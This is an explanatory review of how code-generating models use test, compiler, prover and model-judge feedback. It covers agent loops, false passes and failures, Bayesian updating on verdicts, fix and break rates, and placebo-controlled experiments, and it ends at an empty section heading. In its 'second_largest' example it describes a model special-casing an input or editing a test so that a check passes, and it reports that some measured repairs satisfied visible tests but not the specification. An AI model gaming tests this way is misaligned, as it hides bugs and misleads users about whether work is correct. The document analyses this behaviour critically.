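# How far code-generating models rely on test and verifier feedback

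## The feedback a coding model receives, and what relying on it means

A coding model is a large language model that writes and edits computer programs. Products built on these models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also let the model run a program, read the results and revise its work. The results, called execution feedback, are the program's output, any error messages, and which tests passed or failed. This feedback catches many mistakes, but it can also be wrong. A model that rewrites its program after every failed test will break a correct program when the test is wrong. Researchers therefore study whether coding models use the feedback at all, what they do when it misleads them, and how much they check for themselves.

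### The loop

A surrounding program, called the harness, runs everything on the model's behalf. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and the harness's own instructions. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

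The model reads the specification, which states what the program should do, and writes a program. The harness runs the program against tests and puts the result into the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then revises the program, stops, or reports to the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the suite again. The model receives only text about the run, which has usually passed through a test runner and perhaps a script that summarises the runner's output.

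Harnesses have different rules for when a model can stop. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave a model three attempts at each problem and ended the exchange early if the tests passed. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a loop with up to five revisions. The controller submits the program automatically if it passes the test, or after a fifth unsuccessful revision, and the model may also choose to submit while the test still fails. Users of Claude Code can install a script that keeps the model from finishing until a check passes. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude Code overrides the script after it blocks the model from finishing eight times in a row. These rules matter when interpreting experiments, because a model that can only submit another program cannot object to the test.

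### A small example

Suppose the specification asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def second_largest(values):
    return sorted(set(values))[-2]
```

`set` removes duplicates, `sorted` puts the remaining values in ascending order, and `[-2]` picks the second-to-last. For the list [5, 5, 3] the program returns 3, which is correct because the distinct values are 5 and 3. But a test in the project expects 5, so the harness reports a failure.

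The test is wrong but plausible. Someone would write it if they took "second-largest" to mean the second item in descending order, and a program that doesn't use `set` passes it. The model can respond in several ways.

- It can change the program. Deleting `set` makes the test pass, and the program now gives a wrong answer for every list whose largest value occurs more than once. A special case that returns 5 for exactly this list would also satisfy the test, with less damage elsewhere and less excuse.
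- It can change the test, so that it expects 3. Here that happens to be correct. The same edit by a model whose program was wrong would destroy the evidence of the bug, which is why many users would not want a model to make it unasked.
- It can check the specification. Going back to the word "distinct" and working out the answer for [5, 5, 3] by hand gives 3. This changes no file, but it tells the model which of the other responses makes sense.
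- It can report the conflict: leave the program alone and tell the user that the test and the specification disagree. That costs the user some attention and leaves the decision with the person who knows what the program is for.

A failure report can also be wrong when the test is right. If the test correctly expects 3 and the program returns 3, the text in the model's context may still report a failure, perhaps because the harness ran an old copy of the file or a script misread the runner's output. The message "1 failed" is the same as with a faulty test, but finding the error takes a different check. Rereading the specification and the test doesn't help, because both agree with the program. Running the program again on [5, 5, 3] and printing the result does. With a faulty test, the failure recurs on every run, and only the specification shows what is wrong.

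Such false reports occur in practice. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because of defects in the source material. In 35 of those, the script that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. In another, a web browser's failure to start counted as a successful check. Three more came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, where a parser mistook the characters "<-" in the output for a test status and an empty report received full credit. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also warn that without a stable environment, a failure may reflect drift in the environment rather than a defect in the program.

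### False failures, false passes and hidden tests

A verifier is anything that judges a program. Its verdict is the pass or fail it returns, not the evidence it gives. A false failure is a fail verdict on a program that meets the specification. Both versions of the example are false failures, one caused by the test and the other by the report. A false pass is a pass verdict on a program that does not meet the specification. The program without `set` would get a false pass if the only test were [5, 3, 1] with an expected answer of 3. Much of the literature, including *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), calls a false pass a false positive and a false failure a false negative.

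To count false passes or false failures, an experimenter needs to know which programs are correct, and usually finds out by running hidden tests that the model never sees. Gehring and colleagues put results from public tests into the conversation and used private tests to judge whether the final program was correct. One reason for the split is that a model can copy an expected output from the feedback into its next answer. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) keeps the names and assertions of its hidden tests out of every message, and tells the agent about at most two observed failures at a time, in the words of a user. Hidden tests can also contain the faults that Yin and colleagues found, which would make the measured rates of false passes and false failures less reliable.

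### What each kind of verifier can get wrong

Visible tests, the ones already in the project, can reject correct code or pass incorrect code. Some have wrong expected values. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose tests required typographical errors in the output, and others whose tests checked something unrelated to the task description. Probably more often, a suite lacks the case that would expose a mistake. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) ran the test suites of open-source projects on patches from three models and then inspected code by hand. It found that failed repairs could go unnoticed because the suites had no relevant case. The categories it lists include empty patches, in which the model had done nothing.

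Tests that the model wrote itself have a further weakness, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the program and the test. A model that overlooked the word "distinct" would leave out `set` and write a test expecting 5, which would pass. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes model-written test suites as mirroring the error patterns of the models that wrote them. Yin and colleagues measured a broader class of model-written checks, covering tool calls and changes to stored data as well as code. Nineteen models each wrote verifiers for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. They were often too strict. One rejected every valid solution to a banking task because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query.

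A compiler or type checker checks the form of a program. It will catch a misspelled name or a string where a number belongs, but it can't determine whether the answer for [5, 5, 3] should be 3 or 5, since both versions of the example compile and return an integer. A clean compile is therefore very often a false pass if it is taken to mean that the program meets its whole specification. False failures also occur, because type checkers reject some programs that would run correctly, and static analysers, which search code for likely bugs without running it, produce many false warnings (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*).

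A formal prover checks by logical deduction that a program satisfies a formal statement for all inputs, while a test covers only one. But a prover can't establish that the statement captures what the user wanted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. The formal statement requires only that the result be zero or more, so the prover accepts a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. They also reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, the prover accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no statement about what the result should be. Those programs may well have been correct, but the proofs did little to show it. In a second pipeline, which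 tied each proof to a separate specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Provers also reject correct programs when their proofs have a gap or lack a lemma.

Model judges, which are language models that read and assess a program, can consider things no test covers, but they can also misread the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why judges made errors. In the largest group of wrongly approved programs (37%), the judge had overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required. Misunderstanding the code accounted for 19% of the wrong rejections. In a few apparent wrong rejections, the judge was right and the benchmark's tests had passed a bad program. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the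 work is sound.

### Feedback as reward and feedback as text

Developers use verdicts in two ways, which people often fail to distinguish when they talk about a model "learning from test results." During training, a verdict can serve as a reward, a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights. When the model is working on a task, a verdict is text in its context and affects only what the model does next in that session.

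Gehring and colleagues use test results both as text in the model's input and as a reward for training. The model writes a program, the public tests run, and any failures go into the conversation for the next attempt. When the attempts end, the final program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. The training algorithm uses this reward, which never appears in the conversation, to make rewarded behaviour more likely on future problems.

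A wrong verdict therefore does different damage in the two roles. If the model reads the faulty test from the example in context, the user may lose one correct program. If the test is used as a reward over many training runs, it penalises the correct program and favours the one without `set`, and the model can carry that habit over to tasks without a planted bad test. The Qwen Team note that false passes reinforce incorrect behaviour and false failures punish correct behaviour.

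Training can use the text of feedback as well as numerical rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a problem, then give the same model the resulting error message and have it reassess each token of its original answer. Training moves the model towards these reassessments. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy this way, against 41.2% with a method that used the numerical reward alone. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly aims to produce a model that performs well when no feedback is available. A good score after training on feedback is therefore not evidence that a model uses feedback while it works.

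### Why following feedback is usually sensible

Running a program shows things that are hard to determine by reading it, such as whether a library function exists in the installed version or whether the code finishes within the time limit. Anthropic advises users to give the model a check it can run, because without one the model can only go by whether the work looks done, and the user has to catch every mistake.

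Experimental evidence supports the advice, showing that a model that has learned to act on test results can benefit substantially from them. After training with Gehring and colleagues' method, their larger model (Llama 3.1 70B) solved 30.3% of a set of competition problems when it made three independent attempts, and 40.1% when it made three attempts in sequence with test results in between. Before that training, the same model solved 26.2% with independent attempts and 27.4% with sequential ones, so it gained almost nothing from the test results. These are 2024 models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models use feedback.

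Reliance, in the sense that a model's next step depends on the feedback, is therefore not a fault. A model that ignored every failed test would keep its correct answer for [5, 5, 3] but also all its bugs. A failed test on newly written code usually points to a mistake in the code, though how far to trust it depends on how often the verifier is wrong. The fault is overreliance, which means following feedback when the available evidence favours not following it. In the example, that evidence is a single word in the specification. Had the specification asked only for "the second-largest value", a test expecting 5 would have been a reasonable clue to what its author meant, and deleting `set` might have been right.

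## How much a verdict should change the model's mind

A specification does not always settle a disagreement as clearly as the word "distinct" does. More often, the program and the test are each probably right on their own, but they conflict. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much a failed test should lower the model's confidence in its program.

The calculation needs three numbers. Let p be the probability that the program is right, judged on everything the model knows before the verdict arrives. Let a be the false-failure rate, the share of right programs that the verifier fails, and b the false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that it passes. A fraction pa of all programs are then right but fail, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − b) are wrong and fail as they should. The probability that a failed program is right is the share of false failures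 among all failures:

P(right | fail) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b))

Suppose p = 0.9 and b = 0.2. (The values in this and the worked examples below are made up for illustration.) Out of 1,000 programs, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and the verifier fails 80 of the wrong ones. If a is 0.05, it also fails 45 right ones, so the probability that a failed program is right is 45/125, or 0.36. If a is 0.3, it fails 270 right ones, and the probability is 270/350, or 0.77. The model should therefore suspect its program in the first case and the test in the second, even though the message, "1 failed", is the same. With these values of p and b, a failed program is equally likely to be right or wrong when a, the false-failure rate, is about 9%.

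The starting probability matters just as much. Suppose the model rereads the specification, works out the answer for [5, 5, 3] by hand, and so raises p to 0.99. With a at 0.05, the program still has a 0.86 probability of being right after a failure.

Experimenters can estimate p by sampling. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) has a model write several programs for the same task, runs the tests on each, and takes the share that pass everything. This share describes the task rather than any particular program, and it includes the tests' errors. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, a true p of 0.9 would show up as 0.875. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which studies sycophancy, instead takes all the inputs from the model's own stated estimates and compares its final estimate with the one Bayes' theorem gives. This tests whether the estimates are consistent with each other, but not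 whether they are accurate. For example, a model that puts a at zero is consistent when it abandons every program that fails, even if the tests sometimes fail correct programs.

The same update is simpler in odds. If p is 0.9, the odds that the program is right are 9 to 1. A verdict multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the chance of that verdict on a right program divided by its chance on a wrong one. For a failure with a = 0.05, the ratio is 0.05/0.8, or 1/16, which turns 9 to 1 into 9 to 16, a probability of 0.36, as before. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the ratio for a pass, (1 − a)/b. Here that is 4.75, which is the most one pass can multiply the odds by, however good the program looks. A pass therefore raises the probability from 0.9 to about 0.98.

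### Random and inverted verdicts

If the verdict is a coin toss, a correct program and an incorrect one are equally likely to fail, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and p stays at 0.9. The same holds whenever a and b add up to 1, as when every program fails because the test runner can't start.

Models sometimes change their answers in response to worthless evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, then showed each model an answer supposedly from a second model, with that model's stated accuracy. With two options, advice that is 50% accurate carries no information. Yet when Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, could not see its first answer, it switched more than half the time after opposing advice of this kind unless its initial confidence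 was above about 0.77. Across all stated accuracies, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' theorem warrants, while agreeing advice moved it by roughly the right amount. The model switched much less often when it could see its first answer, as a coding agent normally can. This was a 2025 model answering trivia, so the 2.6 figure may not apply to current coding agents.

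An inverted verifier fails every right program and passes every wrong one, so a and b are both 1. The formula then gives P(right | fail) = 1, which means that a failure proves the program right, and a pass proves it wrong. These verdicts are as informative as perfect ones if the model knows they are inverted, but a model that takes them at face value will throw away the right programs. Reversing an imperfect verifier also preserves its information. After the verdicts of the verifier with a = 0.05 and b = 0.2 are swapped, a failure leaves the program right with probability 0.98, the same probability that a pass gave before the swap.

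Training can't recover this information in the same way, because the algorithm uses the reward as given. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a common training method using the quantity J, which equals 1 − a − b. When J is positive, training reduces the share of wrong answers. When J is zero, the share only drifts, and when J is negative, it grows until accuracy falls to zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise, uses the same reasoning to explain why training appeared to collapse in one experiment once half the verdicts were randomly flipped. J was then zero, so the model had nothing to learn from. Unlike the training algorithm, a model that reads a verdict as text can treat "fail" as "pass".

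Passing an ordinary test can also be evidence against a program. *CVeDRL* (2026) analyzes this for model-generated tests. Let v be the probability that a test's expected value is valid, and c the probability that the test reaches the faulty code in a wrong program. In this simplified account, a correct program passes with probability v. A wrong program fails only if the test reaches the fault and has a valid expected value, so it passes with probability 1 − vc. Passing is evidence for the program only if v is greater than 1/(1 + c). If tests reach the fault half the time, more than two-thirds of them need valid expected values before a pass should raise the model's confidence in the program.

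### Finding out that a verifier is inverted

When a model's own programs keep failing, the verdicts may be inverted or the programs may be wrong. The model can tell which with a known-answer check, in which it submits a program it already knows is right, perhaps for a specification as simple as "return the input unchanged", and looks at the verdict.

Suppose the model starts with a 2% probability that the verifier is inverted, and expects a 5% false-failure rate if it isn't. An inverted verifier is certain to fail the known-right program. After one failure the probability of inversion is

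0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

A second failure, independent of the first, replaces 0.05 with 0.05² and raises the probability of inversion to about 0.89. If the program passes instead, the model can rule out full inversion. A failure is much weaker evidence when the right answer isn't known in advance. On an ordinary program with p = 0.9, it would raise the probability of inversion only from 2% to about 13%, since the program might be wrong.

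This calculation allows for only a normal verifier or an inverted one. A broken test runner that fails everything would also fail both known-right programs. To tell a broken runner from an inverted verifier, the model should also submit a program it knows is wrong, which the inverted verifier would pass and the broken runner would fail. These checks require a harness that accepts extra submissions. In a loop with three attempts per problem, like the one Gehring and colleagues used, each check would use up an attempt.

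### Why a second run of the same test adds nothing

That calculation depends on the verdicts being independent. The earlier failed program, with p = 0.9, a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, is right with probability 0.36. If the model runs the test again, sees another failure and multiplies the odds by 1/16 a second time, it gets a probability of 0.03 and will almost certainly discard the program. But a faulty test fails the same right program on every run, just as a sound test fails the same wrong one. The second failure was therefore certain whether the program was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.36.

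Rerunning a test helps with intermittent faults, such as a timeout on a busy machine. Suppose intermittent faults account for 3 percentage points of the 5% false-failure rate, and faulty tests for the other 2. Each repeated failure then makes an intermittent fault less likely, and the probability that the program is right falls towards 0.18. More reruns can't push it below that, because they can't expose faulty tests.

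A check adds new information only if its errors have a different source from the model's, as when the model derives an expected value separately from the specification. An error rate alone doesn't show how much a check adds. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this explains why training studies seem to disagree about noisy verifiers: studies that found the noise harmless had flipped labels at random, while a study that found it destructive had used wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that deliberately corrupted verdicts miss some of the ways real verifiers fail, so its experiments also use a language model as a verifier to predict whether each test would pass.

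### When to revise and when to keep

Knowing how likely the program is to be wrong doesn't settle what to do with it. A revision may leave a wrong program wrong, and it may damage a right one. The fix rate is the share of wrong programs that revision makes right, and the break rate is the share of right programs that it makes wrong. If the two kinds of outcome matter equally, the model should revise when

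P(wrong | fail) × fix rate > P(right | fail) × break rate

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, proves an equivalent rule for any detector that sends suspect answers back for another attempt. Retrying raises accuracy only if the share of suspect answers that are wrong exceeds the break rate divided by the sum of the break and fix rates. The break rate is the share of correct answers that a retry makes wrong, and the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that a retry corrects.

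With a fix rate of 0.5 and a break rate of 0.3, that threshold is 0.375. In the example with a = 0.05, a failed program is wrong with probability 0.64, so the model should revise it. With a = 0.3, the probability is 0.23, so the model should keep the program. At these fix and break rates, even a program that is 60% likely to be right is worth revising, because its 40% chance of being wrong exceeds the threshold.

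The break rate depends heavily on how the model revises. A model that keeps revising until a faulty test like the one for `second_largest` passes will break every right program it succeeds in changing. If the break rate is 1 and the fix rate stays at 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.67. That is just above 0.64, so the model would do better to keep its program even when only 5% of right programs fail. Checking the test's expected value first would be better still, but the rule doesn't include that option.

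Hegde measured a case in which feedback barely helped. A detector checked answers to school mathematics problems from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, and sent back 540, of which 473 were wrong. On retrying, the model repaired 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of eight. Of the answers sent back, 87.6% were wrong, just above the 85.9% needed to break even. By Hegde's estimate, even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only 66 answers out of 1,319, because the model rarely repaired a wrong answer. These rates are a poor guide to current models, but the same break-even calculation applies to any of them.

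*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) likewise distinguishes spotting a wrong answer from predicting whether a revision will help. It also requires any policy for choosing when to revise to do better than both revising every answer and revising none. Comparing the policy only with the unrevised answers would credit it with gains that came from revision in general.

Revision can improve a model's answers even when the feedback carries no information. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) answered every reply from several small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the reply was right. Given 1,024 tokens to respond, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers to a multiple-choice test and abandoned 14% of its right ones. At those rates, the challenge helps any model whose first answers are less than 76% accurate. Qwen3-4B started at 66% and gained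 5.7 points. With 96 tokens, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared. A model may therefore do better after a failed test because the message prompted it to think again, not because it used the verdict.

### Four cases and their measures

Once hidden tests have shown which programs are right, each trial falls into one of four cases, because the first program is either right or wrong and so is the verdict on it.

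| First program | Verdict | Best response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (a true pass) | Keep the program | Break rate after true passes |
| Right | Wrong (a false failure) | Keep the program and report the conflict | Break rate after false failures; override rate for planted errors |
| Wrong | Right (a true failure) | Revise | Fix rate after true failures |
| Wrong | Wrong (a false pass) | Keep checking | Fix rate after false passes |

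The share of wrong answers fixed and the share of right answers broken have different denominators, and combining them into one score hides both. *BiVerify* (2026) reports them separately for mathematics problems, starting from 543 right answers and 647 wrong ones. Its method fixed 261 of the wrong answers (40.3%) and broke 22 of the right ones (4.1%). A competing method, ProgCo, fixed 61 and broke 20. An overall score would show that *BiVerify*'s method did better, but not that it fixed 200 more answers while breaking only two more.

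Studies of people who take advice from AI systems use a similar design. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by whether the person's first answer and the advice were right, then scores separately how well people keep right answers and how well they accept right advice. The switch fraction is a cruder measure of how often people change their answer to match the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately, because appropriate reliance requires both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

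Two further rates apply when an experimenter plants an error in the feedback. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) define the adoption rate as how often the planted error appears in the model's final answer, out of the cases where it appeared in a tool's response. This rate covers both rows of the table in which the feedback is wrong. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model answers correctly without the tool, which in their experiments means at least twice in three separate attempts.

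The override rate resembles the break rate after false failures, but the two differ. Yang and colleagues use separate runs to establish what the model can do, so it may never have written the right answer in the session where it adopts the wrong one. The override rate also counts only cases where the model adopts the planted error, while the break rate counts any switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

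### Why a high adoption rate doesn't show overreliance

If a model cannot predict what a program will print, it should adopt what the tool returns, which means it will also adopt planted errors. An experimenter who corrupts every return also creates a situation the model had no reason to expect. Someone whose calculator has been right for years will copy down its first wrong answer. Yang and colleagues therefore say that adoption alone does not establish overreliance.

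The override rate is better evidence, but it can also include reasonable decisions. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and the model answers a certain item correctly in two attempts out of three. When the two disagree, and setting aside cases where both are wrong, the probability that the model is right is only about 0.10. It should take the tool's answer, even though doing so after a planted error counts as an override. If the model were right 99% of the time, that probability would be 0.84, and giving up its answer would be a mistake. The model should also consider the output itself. If a tool prints a negative sum for two positive numbers, the model should put little trust in that result, however reliable the tool usually is.

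Much research on human advice-taking defines overreliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and describe it as accepting incorrect advice. That definition includes accepting errors that nobody could have detected. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to it in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare the decision-maker with an ideal Bayesian who has the same information, and define overreliance as following the advice more often than the Bayesian would when it differs from the decision-maker's own answer. This standard is more useful for coding models because it doesn't penalize a model for lacking information.

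Guo and colleagues' framework also separates two kinds of loss that a single rate would combine. One comes from following advice too often or too seldom, and the other, discrimination loss, comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Suppose two models each revise after 60% of failed tests, which is the ideal share. One revises mostly wrong programs, while the other picks at random and so breaks many more correct ones. The second model's shortfall is discrimination loss, since it revises at the ideal rate. Making it revise less often wouldn't fix this, because it would then leave more real bugs in place.

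## Testing whether feedback is used at all: random, mismatched and placebo feedback

A fix rate measures how often a model corrects its errors after feedback, but the feedback may not have caused the corrections. Lee's small models corrected many wrong answers after a challenge that contained no information. A coding model that repairs its program after a failed test may also have succeeded just because it got another attempt.

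Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, independently each time. The chance that at least one of three attempts is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If a researcher shows the model its test results between attempts and the solve rate rises from 20% to 49% over three attempts, there is no sign that the results helped. If it rises only to 35%, the results did harm, even though a before-and-after comparison would show a 15-point improvement.

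### The controls

To separate these effects, researchers give a model the same number of further attempts under different conditions. A version of `second_largest` without `set`, for example, returns 5 for [5, 5, 3] instead of the specified 3.

- With true feedback, the model sees its program and a message that [5, 5, 3] should give 3 but gave 5.
- With resampling, it sees only the specification and starts again, without knowing that anything failed.
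- With a placebo, it sees its program and a message of similar length and layout that contains nothing about the failure, such as a reminder to handle unusual inputs.
- With mismatched feedback, it sees its program and a genuine failure message from another problem, say one about parsing dates.

If true feedback beats the placebo, the model used the content of the message. The feedback was worth having if it also beats resampling, which it may not, because seeing a failed program can tie a model to a bad approach and a good message may only make up for that. A tie with the placebo is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the message or acted on it without getting any closer to a correct program. A low solve rate with mismatched feedback could mean that the model was misled or only that it lacked useful information, and comparing that rate with the placebo's helps distinguish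 the two.

Researchers usually give each condition the same number of attempts, but this may not equalise the amount of text used. A prompt that contains a failed program and a message is longer than one that contains only the task, and a small edit takes far less text than a new program. Scoring a problem as solved if any attempt passes the hidden tests, as some studies do, is fair to all conditions but leaves out a practical step. Outside an experiment, someone has to choose among the fresh programs, normally by running the visible tests. A verdict can therefore be useful for picking a program even when the model gains nothing from reading it.

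İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, notes that research on self-repair still measures feedback without placebo controls. Leaving them out can make feedback look more useful than it is. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication of an earlier study, test feedback gave the highest repair rate, 66.6% on the first try. But a simple request to repair the program, with no test details, was competitive, and on HumanEval it did slightly better. Without that second condition, the study would have credited the tests with repairs that the model could make without them.

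### Failure messages from another problem

Gehring and colleagues ran an early test with mismatched feedback in 2024, on the models they had trained to act on test results. Before training, their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 11.8% of the competition problems with three independent attempts and 10.5% with three attempts that had test results in between. After training, it solved 9.7% and 16.0%. The larger model had also become better at independent attempts, which may account for part of its improvement with test results. The smaller one had become worse at them, so its gain must have come from something in the sequence of attempts, and the test was necessary to check whether that was the feedback.

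The trained models may do better because they use the feedback messages, or because they have learned to vary their attempts. Before training, they often resubmitted the same code after a failure, so merely trying something different each time would solve more problems. To test these explanations, the researchers ran an incorrect program for another problem on that problem's tests, then showed the model the resulting failures in place of its own.

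Both trained models then repaired far fewer of their errors. A single dialogue was less likely to end in a correct program, and this loss grew as the researchers allowed more attempts. But the chance that at least one of ten dialogues succeeded fell only slightly, apparently because the models kept producing varied programs without relevant messages, and some of those programs were right. Training had taught the models to vary their attempts and to aim their repairs at the reported failure.

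The random messages appeared only after real failures, and the harness still ended the dialogue when a program passed the true public tests. Even a message describing another program's error therefore correctly indicated that the model's own program had failed. The experiment shows that the models used the details in failure messages, but it did not test how they would respond to a wrong verdict.

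Gehring and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with no test results in the conversation, only a request to try again. It solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% when trained with the results. This comparison isolates the effect of the test results less well, because the version without them had to write all three programs even if an earlier one had passed.

### Placebos in very small models

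*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the parts of a feedback message more finely. The experiment used three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 cases. Each case was a small Python problem on which one of the models had already failed the visible tests eight times. Every condition allowed four more attempts, and a case counted as solved if any of the four passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

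| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Its failed program and the failed test cases | 26 |
| The failed test cases only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The placebo had the same program, instruction, layout and number of bullet points as true feedback, but with general reminders in place of the test cases. The models solved 22 cases with true feedback but not with the placebo, and 7 with the placebo but not with true feedback. So even these tiny models seem to have used the information in the test cases. This evidence is tentative, because the models solved more cases with the placebo than with true feedback in a separate sample of 60.

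No condition beat resampling. A model that saw only its failed program did much worse than one that started afresh, and adding the failed test cases closed the gap. İşcan therefore describes the feedback as repairing harm done by the prompt containing the old code. It is uncertain whether the code itself caused that harm, because including it also made the prompt about three times as long. The instruction saying that the previous solution had failed was not clearly the cause either. When İşcan added only that instruction to the resampling prompt, the number of solved cases changed by three, which chance could easily explain.

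As İşcan points out, the tie at 26 does not prove that the two methods are equally good. It also depends on how many attempts are allowed. After two attempts, true feedback had produced 17 of its 26 successes, while resampling had produced only 8. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but someone limited to two attempts might reasonably have preferred the feedback.

### Using a failed test to decide where to edit

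Larger models can also do better by starting again. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters. Here the failed tests determined which lines the model could rewrite. A standard formula scores each line by how closely running it goes with failure:

suspiciousness = f / √(F × (f + p))

Each line's suspiciousness score is f/√(F(f + p)), where F is the number of failed tests, f is the number of failed tests that run the line, and p is the number of passed tests that run it. With two failed tests, a line that both of them run and no passed test runs scores 2/√4, or 1. If six passed tests also run it, the score drops to 2/√16, or 0.5. In the first condition, the harness removed the lines with the highest scores and asked the model to fill the gap. In the placebo condition, it removed the same number of lines from elsewhere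 in the program. In the third condition, the model wrote a new program from the task alone. Each condition had 16 attempts.

Only 44 of the 488 failed programs (9.0%) could be included in the comparison using only their visible tests, too few for a clear result. Of the rest, 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones, and for many others the suspicious lines covered too much of the program to be a useful guide. Jha therefore chose the lines using extra tests, which a real user wouldn't have, and this raised the number of usable programs to 177.

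On those programs, 10.1% of fresh attempts succeeded, compared with 4.3% of edits at the suspicious lines and 1.1% of placebo edits elsewhere. The gap between the two kinds of edit suggests that the tests pointed to roughly the right place, but it wasn't statistically reliable in any single model. The advantage of fresh attempts over targeted edits was statistically reliable in two of the three models, while the third, Gemma 4, showed no clear difference. Fresh attempts also did better in a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, where only 0.6% of targeted edits succeeded.

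One reason is that in 48.9% of targeted attempts, the model restored the deleted lines exactly, because the surrounding code implied them. Excluding every attempt that reproduced the old program narrowed the difference to 8.5% for targeted edits against 11.3% for new programs. Letting the model rewrite about five lines instead of one didn't close it. A targeted edit took about 22 generated tokens, against 371 for a new program, but 16 targeted edits solved only 6.8% of the problems, fewer than one new program did.

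This experiment provides little evidence about how models read feedback, because the models filling the gaps saw the surrounding code but no test results. It does show that correct information from a failed test can be a poor basis for revision if it confines the model to its first approach. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites a related explanation from research on competition problems, where repair can do worse than repeated sampling because the model has misunderstood the problem. For example, examining one line of code won't reveal that the model misread "distinct" in the problem.

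### When the model predicts its own feedback

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) replaces real execution with the model's own predictions. The model writes a program, predicts the program's output for each public test, and then receives the input, the expected output and its prediction. It can submit the program or revise it, up to nine times.

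Models not trained for this scored lower than if they had answered once. Qwen3-32B fell from 44.7% to 34.1% on one set of competition problems and from 58.6% to 38.5% on another. Meta's CWM fell by 4.8 and 7.4 points. After examining the outputs by hand, the researchers reported that the models predicted poorly and ignored the feedback. Ignoring the feedback can't fully explain the drop, because a model that disregarded the predictions and submitted its first program would have kept its original score. The loop must have lowered scores in some other way, perhaps by prompting needless rewrites. If the predictions were that poor, it was also reasonable to ignore them.

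Maimon and colleagues then trained CWM to predict execution and to revise its programs using real test results, and tested it with its own predictions as feedback. On hidden tests, 57.8% of its first programs and 63.2% of its final programs were correct. Revision fixed 24.6% of the programs that were initially wrong (10.4% of all programs) and broke 8.7% of those that were initially correct (5.0% of all programs). On the public tests alone, the fix rate was 51% and the break rate was 2%. Many of the model's repairs satisfied the tests it could see but did not meet the full specification.

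The final score was 65.3% when real execution replaced the trained model's predictions, so the predictions were nearly as useful as real execution. But there was no placebo, so some of the gain may have come from the chance to reconsider. The model scored higher when it wrote ten independent programs and used its predictions only to choose one than when it revised a single program over up to ten turns. The researchers suspect that, when revising, it kept patching one solution when it should have explored others.

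### How specific the message has to be

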